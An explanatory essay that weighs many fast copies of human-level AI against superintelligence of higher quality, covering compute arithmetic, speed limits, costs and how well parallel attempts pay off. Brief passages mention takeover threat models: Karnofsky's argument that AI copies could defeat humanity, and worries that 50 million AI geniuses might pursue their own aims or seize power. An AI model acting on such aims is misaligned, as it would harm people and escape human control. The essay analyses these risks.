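# Many fast copies of human-level AI or intelligence beyond the human level: where transformative gains would come from

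## Number, speed and quality: what is being compared

Artificial intelligence could transform the economy and science in two ways. Data centres could run very large numbers of systems that are each about as capable as a person but work many times faster. Alternatively, a system could reach a quality of thought that no human has. Much writing about AI calls both "superintelligence", although they suit different problems and would need different laws.

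Two imaginary data centres illustrate the difference between the routes. The first runs a million copies of a system as good as a capable professional, such as a structural engineer or a laboratory chemist. A copy is one running instance of a trained model, working on its own stream of tasks. Each copy works ten times as fast as the person would (a speed multiplier of ten) and never stops, so in a week the data centre does 1.68 billion hours of professional work, as much as 42 million people on a forty-hour week. The second data centre runs five systems that are no faster than people but think better than anyone alive and can solve problems that have defeated every specialist. The first data centre would quickly clear a country's backlog of structural calculations, on which the second would make little progress. It is much less obvious which would do more for medicine or economic growth.

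### Three forms of superintelligence

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considers intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general domains, and distinguishes speed, collective and quality forms.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several factors of ten. At 10,000 times human speed, a mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a thousand years of thinking in one working day. Physical processes would not speed up. A cell culture that needs a week would still need a week, and a dropped teacup would seem to the 10,000-times mind to take hours to reach the carpet. Bostrom therefore expects such minds to prefer digital work.

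Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". His baseline is the early twenty-first century, and increasing the world's population by half would fall far short of the threshold. He illustrates the idea with MegaEarth, a planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If one person in every 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at the same time.

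It is unclear whether 700,000 Einsteins would do 700,000 times the work of one. In *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant noted that Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people, and that the far greater number of trained composers today has not yielded a thousand Mozarts. He argued that a field can recognise and absorb only so much genius. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, but as one of them conceded, the historical record fits either explanation. The difference matters a good deal for a million AI copies, because better organisation would fix a field's limited ability to absorb genius but would do little about a shortage of easy discoveries.

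A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Because none exists, Bostrom illustrates the idea by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants probably have more raw computing power than people do, and ants live in large, orderly societies, but neither has anything like human language or long-range planning. Even with intensive training, chimpanzees acquire only a little of either. Speed and numbers don't explain this gap, so the explanation must lie in the architecture of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would surpass humans by at least as much as humans surpass these animals in intelligence. In a short essay with the same title as the book, Bostrom (2009) had guessed that such "qualitative" advantages might matter more than processing power and memory, though he granted that they are harder to predict.

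Quality is separate from speed in practice, though it may not be in principle. A participant in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, another thread from the same reading group, took up a note in the book that a person with enough paper can carry out, step by step, any computation that a machine can. In principle, then, a quality superintelligence could be just an extremely fast human. But at one step a second, a person would need about 63 years to follow a single second of a two-gigahertz processor's work. The practical distinction is the one that matters for science and the economy, so quality superintelligence is best understood as a system that can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even with more time or more people.

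Bostrom calls what a system can do by itself its direct reach. Speed is best suited to long chains of steps that must be done in order, and numbers to work that splits into parts or needs many kinds of expertise. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, which a person working at ten times normal speed does ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side do it only a bit sooner. Quality has the widest direct reach, "in some vague sense", because it could extend to problems whose parts depend on each other so tightly that nobody can check a partial solution on its own. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust. The example is persuasive for novels, but it leaves open whether drug design is similarly hard to divide among many workers or can be split up as construction can.

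Indirect reach is what a system could do after first building something better. Bostrom holds that the three forms have equal indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology for the other two. Present-day humanity could do the same, more slowly, if it is able to build any of them at all. This complicates the view that a million copies of a professional-level system are the modest option, because some of the copies can be AI researchers, and their own ability does not determine how capable a system they can eventually build.

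### Which human?

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay in favour of stopping short of both human-level general AI and superintelligence, objects that "human level" doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "a human" supplies no reference point, and that any one person is competent only at the narrow range of tasks to which life has adapted them. This seems correct as an objection to formal definitions, but a rough comparison is still useful, provided that whoever makes it specifies which human they mean.

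Some writers take "human level" to mean the level of the average person. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of them already. *Keep the Future Human* requires full AGI to match or exceed top human capability. A good professional falls between these two standards. An earlier DeepMind scheme, "Levels of AGI", ranks systems from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". It ties these levels to human percentiles, although, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, the link between percentile and level needs further specification.

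On the most demanding reading of "human-level", a system matches the best expert in each field. No actual human can do this, since one person can learn only a few fields. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) makes this point and adds that an AI could, at least in theory, have every skill that any human has. Such a system would be "human-level" in each field but far more capable overall than any individual.

Whether number or quality matters more depends on what "human-level" means. If a million average adults worked on new medicines, most of them could not interpret an assay, so nearly all the gain would have to come from improving their abilities. With a million competent medicinal chemists, more of the gain could come from their number. A million copies that each combine the skills of the best chemist, the best toxicologist and the best statistician might deliver much of what people hope for from superintelligence,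 with no single skill outside the human range. Here, "human-level AI" without further qualification means a system that does cognitive work about as well as a competent human professional, which is the most useful default because exams, wages and job descriptions already partly define that standard.

Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that does so in a tenth of the time or less. They also allow the system to consist of millions of instances, explicitly to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives. A sufficiently well-organised group of fast, professional-level copies could therefore meet this definition even if no copy thinks better than a professional. The definition is reasonable for a report about what AI as a whole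 might achieve, but a forecast that uses it cannot show whether the gain would come from the number of copies or their quality.

### The country of geniuses

The best-known picture of a transformed world also combines number, speed and quality. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeats the definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use every interface available to a remote worker, more skilfully than the most capable humans. It carries out tasks that take hours, days or weeks without supervision, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers that trained it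 can then run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together, and some might be specialised by further training. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's speeds are at the bottom of Bostrom's range for a speed superintelligence, and the country has enough copies that it might count as a collective superintelligence. Its quality is harder to classify. Each copy is well above human-level AI in the professional sense, and above nearly every living person. But the definition doesn't require a copy to do anything that a large team of excellent humans couldn't do with a few more decades. For instance, one of Amodei's examples is proving an unsolved theorem, which humans do every year.

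The benefits that Amodei expects from his country of geniuses are therefore not evidence of what a million ordinary professionals would achieve, or that anyone needs a mind beyond the human range. Without the copies and the speed, the country would be a single genius working at an ordinary pace. If its members were professionals instead of geniuses, it would be the data centre of the opening example, with its 42 million full-time equivalents.

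One objection to the picture applies to both routes, because geniuses and professionals would both have to wait for industrial plants to make the materials they need. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) compares Amodei's country with Los Alamos, where the United States gathered many of the best physicists alive to design the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculates that the laboratory took 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium took 80 percent. Budget shares don't measure how much each contributed, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, told Congress that there would have been no bomb without the scientists. He also said that scientists alone would not have produced one.

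### Jagged capabilities

Real AI systems have different levels of ability at different tasks. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) explains the common term "jagged intelligence" as the idea of an uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do. A jagged system is far above humans at some tasks and below them at others, and some extreme cases appeared in the autumn of 2026.

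In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, made with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians reported that the proof compiles in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step (Linford 2026, *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker*). People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one Riemann meant. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* relays that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and also calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

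Google DeepMind and the testing firm Artificial Analysis worked with experts from 83 occupations to build a benchmark of 200 office tasks. In one task, the system receives the plans, sections and elevations of a five-storey building and has to find inconsistencies in the doors and windows. Google estimates that an experienced specialist would need three to eight hours per task. *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, met 56.6 percent of the harder criteria. This figure is a weighted average of requirements met, not the share of projects finished, but a client would probably not accept that result from an architect.

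The gaps also change over time. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index, published in April 2026, cited a leading model that read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. By November, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, found that simple errors were no longer the problem. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes having the model choose a research question, find the data and write the paper. On a first read, the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mowshowitz's review *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* similarly finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out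 what the user wanted.

Feedback may be part of the reason. The Korea Times observes that AI has gone furthest in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where training data are plentiful and answers are quickly and clearly right or wrong. Taste and judgment offer neither advantage. The pattern also looks similar across models. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for each of several systems and found that the systems differed more in overall level than in relative strengths, with language and factual memory near the top and action planning near the bottom. Without further training, a million copies of one model all have the same weaknesses, so they cannot cover for one another as a million different people can.

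Uneven abilities make a single "human level" hard to define, even after specifying which human to compare against. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't reliably check a floor plan is above the professional standard on the first task and below it on the second. Requiring professional performance on every task would place the system below human level, perhaps for years, while requiring superiority on only one would mean that pocket calculators reached human level long ago.

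### If rivals stopped at the human level

If rival governments or companies kept to an agreement not to develop AI beyond the human level, they would give up whatever only quality superintelligence could achieve directly. They might still keep a great deal, since copies could go on getting cheaper under this ceiling. Genewein and colleagues expect cheap, abundant cognitive work, which they call "Cognitive Industrialization", even if the most advanced models stop improving. Some would say that a large enough group of copies already breaks the rule, and *Keep the Future Human* counts extreme speed and very large aggregates among the marks of superintelligence. A cap on hardware would not be enough by itself to enforce the ceiling. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) notes that a system held to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

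Amodei asks readers to imagine a national security adviser who learns that 50 million geniuses have appeared somewhere in the world. The adviser would worry about the geniuses' own aims, and about who else might use them to cause destruction or seize power. It is unclear how much of that worry would remain if the 50 million were merely competent. Indirect reach is one reason to think some of it would, since competent researchers can work on the systems that the ceiling forbids. The lost gains from a ceiling matter as much as the danger. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, argues that without a good plan for what follows even a well-behaved superintelligence, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one. Governments could act on that view without giving up much if most of the gain lies below the ceiling, but if most of it lies above, every party to the agreement has a strong reason to cheat.

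## How computing power becomes copies and speed

The number of copies that a data centre can run depends on its chips and on how much computation each copy needs. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and rate chips in FLOP per second. The number of copies, N, is then:

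N = usable FLOP per second ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per copy)

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and gets 10 percent of that speed in practice because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. It then has 10¹⁹ usable FLOP per second. If the model needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and each copy writes 50 tokens per second, one copy uses 10¹³ FLOP per second, so the company can run a million copies.

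These round numbers are illustrative, but most are close to published ones. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated how much hardware OpenAI had in 2025 for inference (running trained models) and how much computation its GPT-5 needed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* (2026) adds figures for newer chips from Nvidia, the main supplier.

| Input | Example | Published value |
| --- | --- | --- |
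| Chips | 100,000 | 480,000 for OpenAI's inference, counted in Nvidia H100s (Epoch AI) |
| FLOP per second per chip | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ for Nvidia's GB200 at low precision (Epoch AI) |
| Share of capacity in use | 10% | 5–30% (Epoch AI) |
| FLOP per token | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1–6 × 10¹¹ for GPT-5 (Epoch AI) |
| Tokens per second per copy | 50 | at least 35 (Epoch AI) |

Epoch used its hardware inputs and ChatGPT's message volume to estimate about 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5. That equals the output of 4.4 million copies, each generating 50 tokens per second without pause.

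### Why a training run implies a workforce

A developer that has just trained a model already has the chips to run many copies of it. When a model processes a token, each active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so running the model takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about 4 more FLOP, bringing the total to about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

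Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes 6PD operations. Running it takes 2P operations per token, so the same amount of computation can generate 6PD ÷ 2P = 3D tokens. In the time that training took, the same hardware could generate three times as much text as the model was trained on.

If training on D tokens lasted T seconds and each copy writes r tokens per second, the training hardware can run 3D ÷ (T × r) copies. The model's size doesn't affect this number, because a bigger model takes more computing power to run but also needed proportionally more hardware to train. For example, a developer that trained on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days could run about 139,000 copies at 50 tokens per second. To run a million, it would need to have trained on 144 trillion tokens in the same period, or on the same 20 trillion in two weeks.

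The factor of three assumes that the chips are as efficient at generating text as they are at training. They usually aren't, because generating text is limited more by memory than by arithmetic. If the chips achieved only a third of their training speed when generating text, the advantage would disappear.

Reinforcement learning also changes the ratio. The model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to favour whatever led to success. Generating the attempts takes the usual 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so part of the hardware is already running copies during training. If the developer trains on every token of every attempt, the total is 8 FLOP, and the hardware could later generate four times as many tokens as the attempts contained. If the developer discards nearly all of the tokens, the ratio falls towards one. Reinforcement learning also tends to make models use more tokens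 per task, so the same flow of tokens completes fewer tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make productive use of longer outputs.

Long contexts reduce the number of copies much more. The context is the text a copy is working with, such as a set of building plans or a large codebase. A copy has to process all of it before it starts writing, then consult a stored record of it for every new token. All the copies on a machine share the model's parameters, but each needs its own record. For Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, Epoch's figures imply that each copy's record takes about 0.3 gigabytes at 8,000 tokens of context and 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000.

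Epoch AI estimates that if the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips had all run this model at the end of 2025, they could have written 20 billion tokens per second while reading 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 written. The rate falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens read, and to 500 million with 128,000. If each copy writes 35 tokens per second, the highest rate supports about 570 million copies and the lowest about 14 million. The simple formula does not capture this forty-fold difference because it counts only the tokens that a copy writes. Professional work often needs long contexts, so the lower figures are probably more realistic.

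### From millions of copies to hundreds of millions

The largest well-known estimate comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who used it to argue that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which uses the human brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. Training would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, of work by one copy. The computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year.

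Each copy in this estimate needs ten times as much computing power as one in the example above. The estimated number of copies is still so high because the training run would take the example's 100,000 chips about 3,200 years. Ordinary training on text could not easily use that much computation. At 50 tokens per second, Karnofsky's copy would have about a trillion active parameters, and its developer would need roughly 8,000 times the 20 trillion training tokens assumed earlier. The estimate also assumes that the developer can pay for the same amount of computing again after training. A company that rented its chips and spent its whole budget on training could not do so immediately, although a system this capable would presumably attract the money.

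Amodei bases his "millions" of copies on the cluster sizes projected for about 2027, but he gives no model size or token count. His speed figures also vary. His definition specifies 10 to 100 times human speed, but when he introduces the 50 million geniuses, he writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", and then assumes that the country of geniuses can take only ten cognitive actions for each human one.

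Anthropic's figure is much smaller, and it counts agents (copies that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) that actually ran. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives "over 30,000" for the whole company. Neither figure includes the copies that serve customers, so they measure only how many agents Anthropic found worth running for its own research, which may be far fewer than its hardware could support.

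The number of agents is likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a fixed model to increase 3.4-fold each year. A company that used a constant share of this capacity to run agents would go from 30,000 agents to a million in just under three years, even if its software never improved.

### How much work is a token?

Converting tokens to human work is the weakest step in all these estimates. One of Epoch AI's two methods starts from an estimate that people think at about 380 words per minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token is equivalent to a token of human thought, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day equal the work of 80 million people.

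The other method uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length, in human working time, of the tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a programmer an hour. An eight-hour day of work would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could deploy between 2.4 million and 24 million AI workers. Epoch's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

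The million copies in the example write 4.3 trillion tokens a day. That equals the work of 18 million people by the thinking-speed method, or of 540,000 to 5.4 million by the METR method. The estimate of how many workers the copies could replace therefore depends on the method, even when the hardware is the same.

Other conversions do little to narrow the range. Epoch notes that some researchers divide the available computing power by that of a human brain, often put at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which would give OpenAI only about 100,000 workers. Milkweed calculates in *Compute as People* that one H100 can do an expert's hour of work in half an hour. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of 2.9 million people on eight-hour days. This is close to Epoch's central estimate, but both estimates rely heavily on software tasks, so it isn't much of an independent check.

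The methods based on software tasks cover only work that models can already complete. When a model cannot do a task at all, no number of tokens equals an hour of human labour. Even when models succeed, they may need human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. But over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. The 3.1 figure measures how long the agents ran, so it does not show that they added the equivalent of three researchers for every person.

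Epoch's conversion is still useful because it becomes more meaningful as models learn to do more of a job. For human-level AI in the professional sense, the problem of tasks that models can't do would largely disappear by definition. The number of tokens per task would still be uncertain, and that alone accounts for a tenfold uncertainty in the METR method.

### Fewer copies, each working faster

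A company can use the same chips to run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. To write one token, a machine has to read all the model's parameters from memory, and it can then use them to advance every copy it is running by one token. The arithmetic units are mostly idle when the machine runs only a few copies, but once there are enough copies to keep those units fully busy, each extra copy slows down all the others.

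Epoch AI works this out for an idealised rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6. If B copies each read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000, the job takes either 1.5 × B milliseconds or 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds, whichever is longer. This gives the following speeds:

| Copies on the rack | Tokens per second per copy | Tokens per second, whole rack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
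| 5,000 | 133 | 667,000 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 667,000 |

Above 870 copies, halving the number of copies doubles each copy's speed, so the rack's total output stays the same. Below 870, further cuts add little speed and reduce total output. Going from 870 copies to 100 makes each one only 1.4 times faster and cuts the rack's output by five-sixths.

Real racks are slower because each step has a fixed delay, which Epoch estimated at about 5 milliseconds when it calibrated its model against 111 test runs. That delay alone would limit a copy to 200 tokens per second. Operators can partly offset it with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single step. Other hardware may be faster, but a company can't convert a million copies into one copy that runs a million times faster.

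How 200 tokens per second compares with human speed depends on how much work each token represents. It is 24 times the estimated speed of human thinking, 380 words per minute. But if the copy needed as many tokens as GPT-5, which uses 100,000 to a million for an hour's worth of human programming, it would take between 8 and 83 minutes to do that work. To reach ten times human speed, the bottom of Amodei's range, it would have to write 280 to 2,800 tokens per second or use fewer tokens.

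Models have been using fewer tokens to do the same task. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27 percent. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. With a reduction like that, a copy generating the same number of tokens per second finishes the same task more than eight times faster.

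If a company can choose, one copy at ten times normal speed is often better than ten copies at normal speed. Finding a fault in a large program may take thirty steps, each depending on the result of the last. Extra copies can't start the later steps early, so the single fast copy finishes sooner. It also avoids the coordination losses of a team, because it doesn't have to explain what it has learned to colleagues. Ten copies are better when the task calls for ten separate attempts, or when most of the time is spent waiting.

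### The limit set by waiting

A faster copy doesn't make a chemical reaction, a software test or a human manager any faster. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in an argument about parallel processors, gives the effect on a whole job. If a share w of the job is waiting and the copy does the rest s times faster, the job as a whole speeds up by:

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

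If 20 percent of a job is waiting and the rest is done 100 times faster, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8, times faster. A speed multiplier of 10 would give about 3.6, and an infinite one would give 5. Raising the multiplier from 10 to 100 therefore adds little unless someone also reduces the waiting. If waiting fell to 1 percent of the job, a multiplier of 100 would make the whole job about 50 times faster.

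While one copy waits for a cell culture, the chips can run other copies, so the delay need not waste the hardware. The waiting copy takes up only the memory that holds its context. A company with thousands of unrelated projects could keep its chips busy this way, even if no single project finished much sooner. Someone who needs one drug quickly would gain much less.

AI companies show signs of this limit. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. The company's agents also act less often than their writing speed might suggest. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from the 30,000 agents, each agent acted about once every 80 seconds on average, though the figures don't separate time spent thinking from time spent waiting for software.

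A small difference in the share of a job spent waiting can greatly change how much faster people must work to double its output. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author, who works on AI safety, guesses that AI researchers would have to work about five times faster for AI progress to double, and rejects a claim by Anthropic that seems to imply about forty times. In a simple application of Amdahl's law, five times corresponds to a job that is 38 percent waiting, and forty times to one that is 49 percent waiting. Real research is more complicated, because people can change what they work on when one part becomes fast. But nobody has measured the waiting share precisely enough to tell 38 percent from 49.

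### Whether anyone could afford the copies

Agents are expensive to run at present. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Peter Steinberger's 100 coding agents cost about $13,000 each per month, or about $3,000 with optimised settings. At those rates, a million agents would cost $3 billion to $13 billion a month. Most companies would pay $3,000 a month for a competent engineer, but many would hesitate to pay $13,000 for an agent that still needs supervision.

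Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially* that forecasts of AI progress neglect cost. METR's graphs show that the length of task the best agents can complete half the time has grown exponentially for seven years, but they leave out what those tasks cost. Over the same period, models have grown about 4,000-fold in parameters and generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency gains have offset part of the resulting increase in cost. If the tasks agents can complete become three times longer each year and the cost per task also triples, an hour's worth of work costs the same as before. If the cost rises faster, AI could become able to do a job but cost more than the person who does it now.

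Ord is also pessimistic about using more compute for training instead. In OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. He concludes that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI replies that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, that there are few data points, and that better training algorithms can make scores rise much faster with training compute. The 10,000 figure looks too uncertain to support a forecast.

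Epoch's main reply is that the cost of any fixed level of ability falls very roughly five to ten times a year. If building a certain complex piece of software costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it, a tenfold annual fall would bring the cost to $500 within two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds the same range in a large set of past and current prices for running benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives a later, higher estimate of 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or 13 times a year.

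There are reasons to discount these rates. Developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate expensive ones, and Epoch concedes that such models can be brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real work. An older Epoch analysis also found falls of between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

Ord and Epoch can both be right, because Ord considers the best system on the day of its release and Epoch considers what the same ability costs later. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, adds a distinction that weakens Ord's case even for new systems. An agent that uses eight times as many tokens on an eight-hour task as on a one-hour task costs no more relative to a person, who would also charge eight times as much. The worrying case is an agent that needs more computation for each hour of human work it replaces.

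Redwood Research tested this on METR's data. At the task length that each new frontier model completes half the time, AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost has not increased. Among tasks that the models completed, longer ones also cost no more than shorter ones relative to the human cost. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord describes his evidence from the METR data as weak and the trend as noisy.

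Current evidence favors Greenblatt's side of the argument for software, but it is less clear for other professional work. METR's tasks have well-defined goals, whereas an engineer often spends much of a project finding out what the client needs. An agent without that knowledge could use many tokens on the wrong approach.

The same distinction applies to AI companies' spending figures. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman find that this usage has recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI also reports that its researchers run more agents at once and give them longer tasks, so this growth doesn't necessarily mean that the same task is becoming more expensive.

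Scarcity could still keep prices up for a while. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. It predicted that access to the best models would become more expensive and that everyday users would move to smaller ones. But Fortune (2026) reports that the average price American businesses pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Part of the reason may be the predicted move to smaller models, since frontier models' share of usage fell from 53 to 45 percent between early August and September.

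The first human-level systems could therefore be too expensive to run in large numbers, as Ord fears, but probably not for long. If a system cost $1,000 per hour of professional work at its release, then even if the price fell only fivefold a year, it would reach $40 within two years, which is less than many professionals earn in an hour.

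## What more copies add: parallel attempts, division of labour and coordination

A company with a million copies can give them all the same problem and keep the best answer, or it can split one large job among them. Repeated attempts need almost no organisation, but they help only with problems that a single copy might solve with luck. Dividing the work lets the copies finish a job too big for any one of them, provided that the parts fit together. If the jobs are unrelated, as when each copy prepares a different tax return, a million copies do a million times the work of one. Losses from crowding and coordination arise only when copies work on the same thing.

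### Many attempts at one problem

If each copy has a probability p of solving a problem, and N copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a single copy has a probability p of 2 percent of solving a problem, it looks nearly useless, but with independent attempts, 35 copies have about an even chance that at least one succeeds, and 100 copies have an 87 percent chance. If p is one in a million, a million copies have a 63 percent chance.

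In real sets of problems, a copy's chance of success varies from problem to problem. Suppose each copy has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in half the set and no chance on the other half, which need an idea that the model never produces. A single copy then solves 1 percent of the set on average, a hundred copies solve about 43 percent, and no number of copies solves more than 50 percent. If the chance were 1 percent for every problem, a single copy would still solve 1 percent on average, but a hundred copies would solve 63 percent and a thousand would solve nearly all of the set. A model's average score is therefore not enough to predict how much it would gain from repetition.

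Copies of one model are likely to all fail on many of the same problems, because they have the same weights. A model picks its words partly at random, so two copies can take different routes through a problem, but every copy lacks the techniques that training never taught and holds any false beliefs that training left. Random word choice gives every possible text some chance, so a copy's chance of solving such a problem is seldom exactly zero, but it can be too small for more copies to make much practical difference. If each copy has a one-in-a-trillion chance, a million copies together have only a one-in-a-million chance.

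Shared errors also limit what copies gain by pooling their judgments. Suppose many copies estimate the cost of a bridge and someone averages their estimates. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average of N copies is as accurate as the average of N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent estimators. At ρ = 0.2, ten copies are as accurate as 3.6 independent estimators, a hundred as accurate as 4.8, and a million as accurate as just under 5.

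*More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) reported that Agent Forest, a method that asks many copies the same question and takes a vote, generally scored higher as the number of copies grew, with the largest gains on problems of middling difficulty. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), however, adding agents with the same model, prompt and settings made votes more accurate only while the group was small, after which each further agent added almost nothing. The paper argues that accuracy depends on how many non-redundant sources of information the group has, which can be far fewer than the number of agents.

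A small trial can show whether a larger group of agents is worth paying for. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is named after Max Ringelmann, who found that people pull less hard on a rope as the group grows. It fits a two-parameter law to a pilot run and estimates how many of N agents contribute independent evidence. If the law's exponent is close to zero, the group's achievement has a hard ceiling, while a positive exponent means that more agents still help. Mixing different models or prompts may raise the exponent, though a developer whose model is far ahead of the others can only mix it with weaker models.

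### Recognising the right answer

The formula gives the chance that a right answer is among the attempts, but someone still has to find it. This is easy for a formal proof, because a computer can check each step. Most professional work has no such test. A vote picks the most common answer, so when only 2 percent of copies are right, the right answer wins only if each wrong answer is even rarer. The usual alternative is "best of N", in which a trained verifier chooses among the attempts (Xie and Lian, 2026, *Adaptive parallel reasoning*).

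A slightly unreliable verifier is good enough for moderately hard problems but almost useless for very hard ones. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of being right, a hundred attempts yield on average two right answers and about one wrong answer that the verifier accepts, so two-thirds of the accepted answers are right. If the chance is 0.01 percent, it takes 10,000 attempts to get one right answer on average, and the verifier also accepts about a hundred wrong ones. Running more copies does not improve this proportion. If the verifier is another copy of the same model, it may also accept the mistakes that the other copies tend to make.

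In fields where answers are slow or expensive to check, extra copies can therefore just move the work from finding answers to testing them. A million copies could propose a million drug candidates in an afternoon, but a laboratory that can test only a thousand would benefit more from better candidates than from more of them.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

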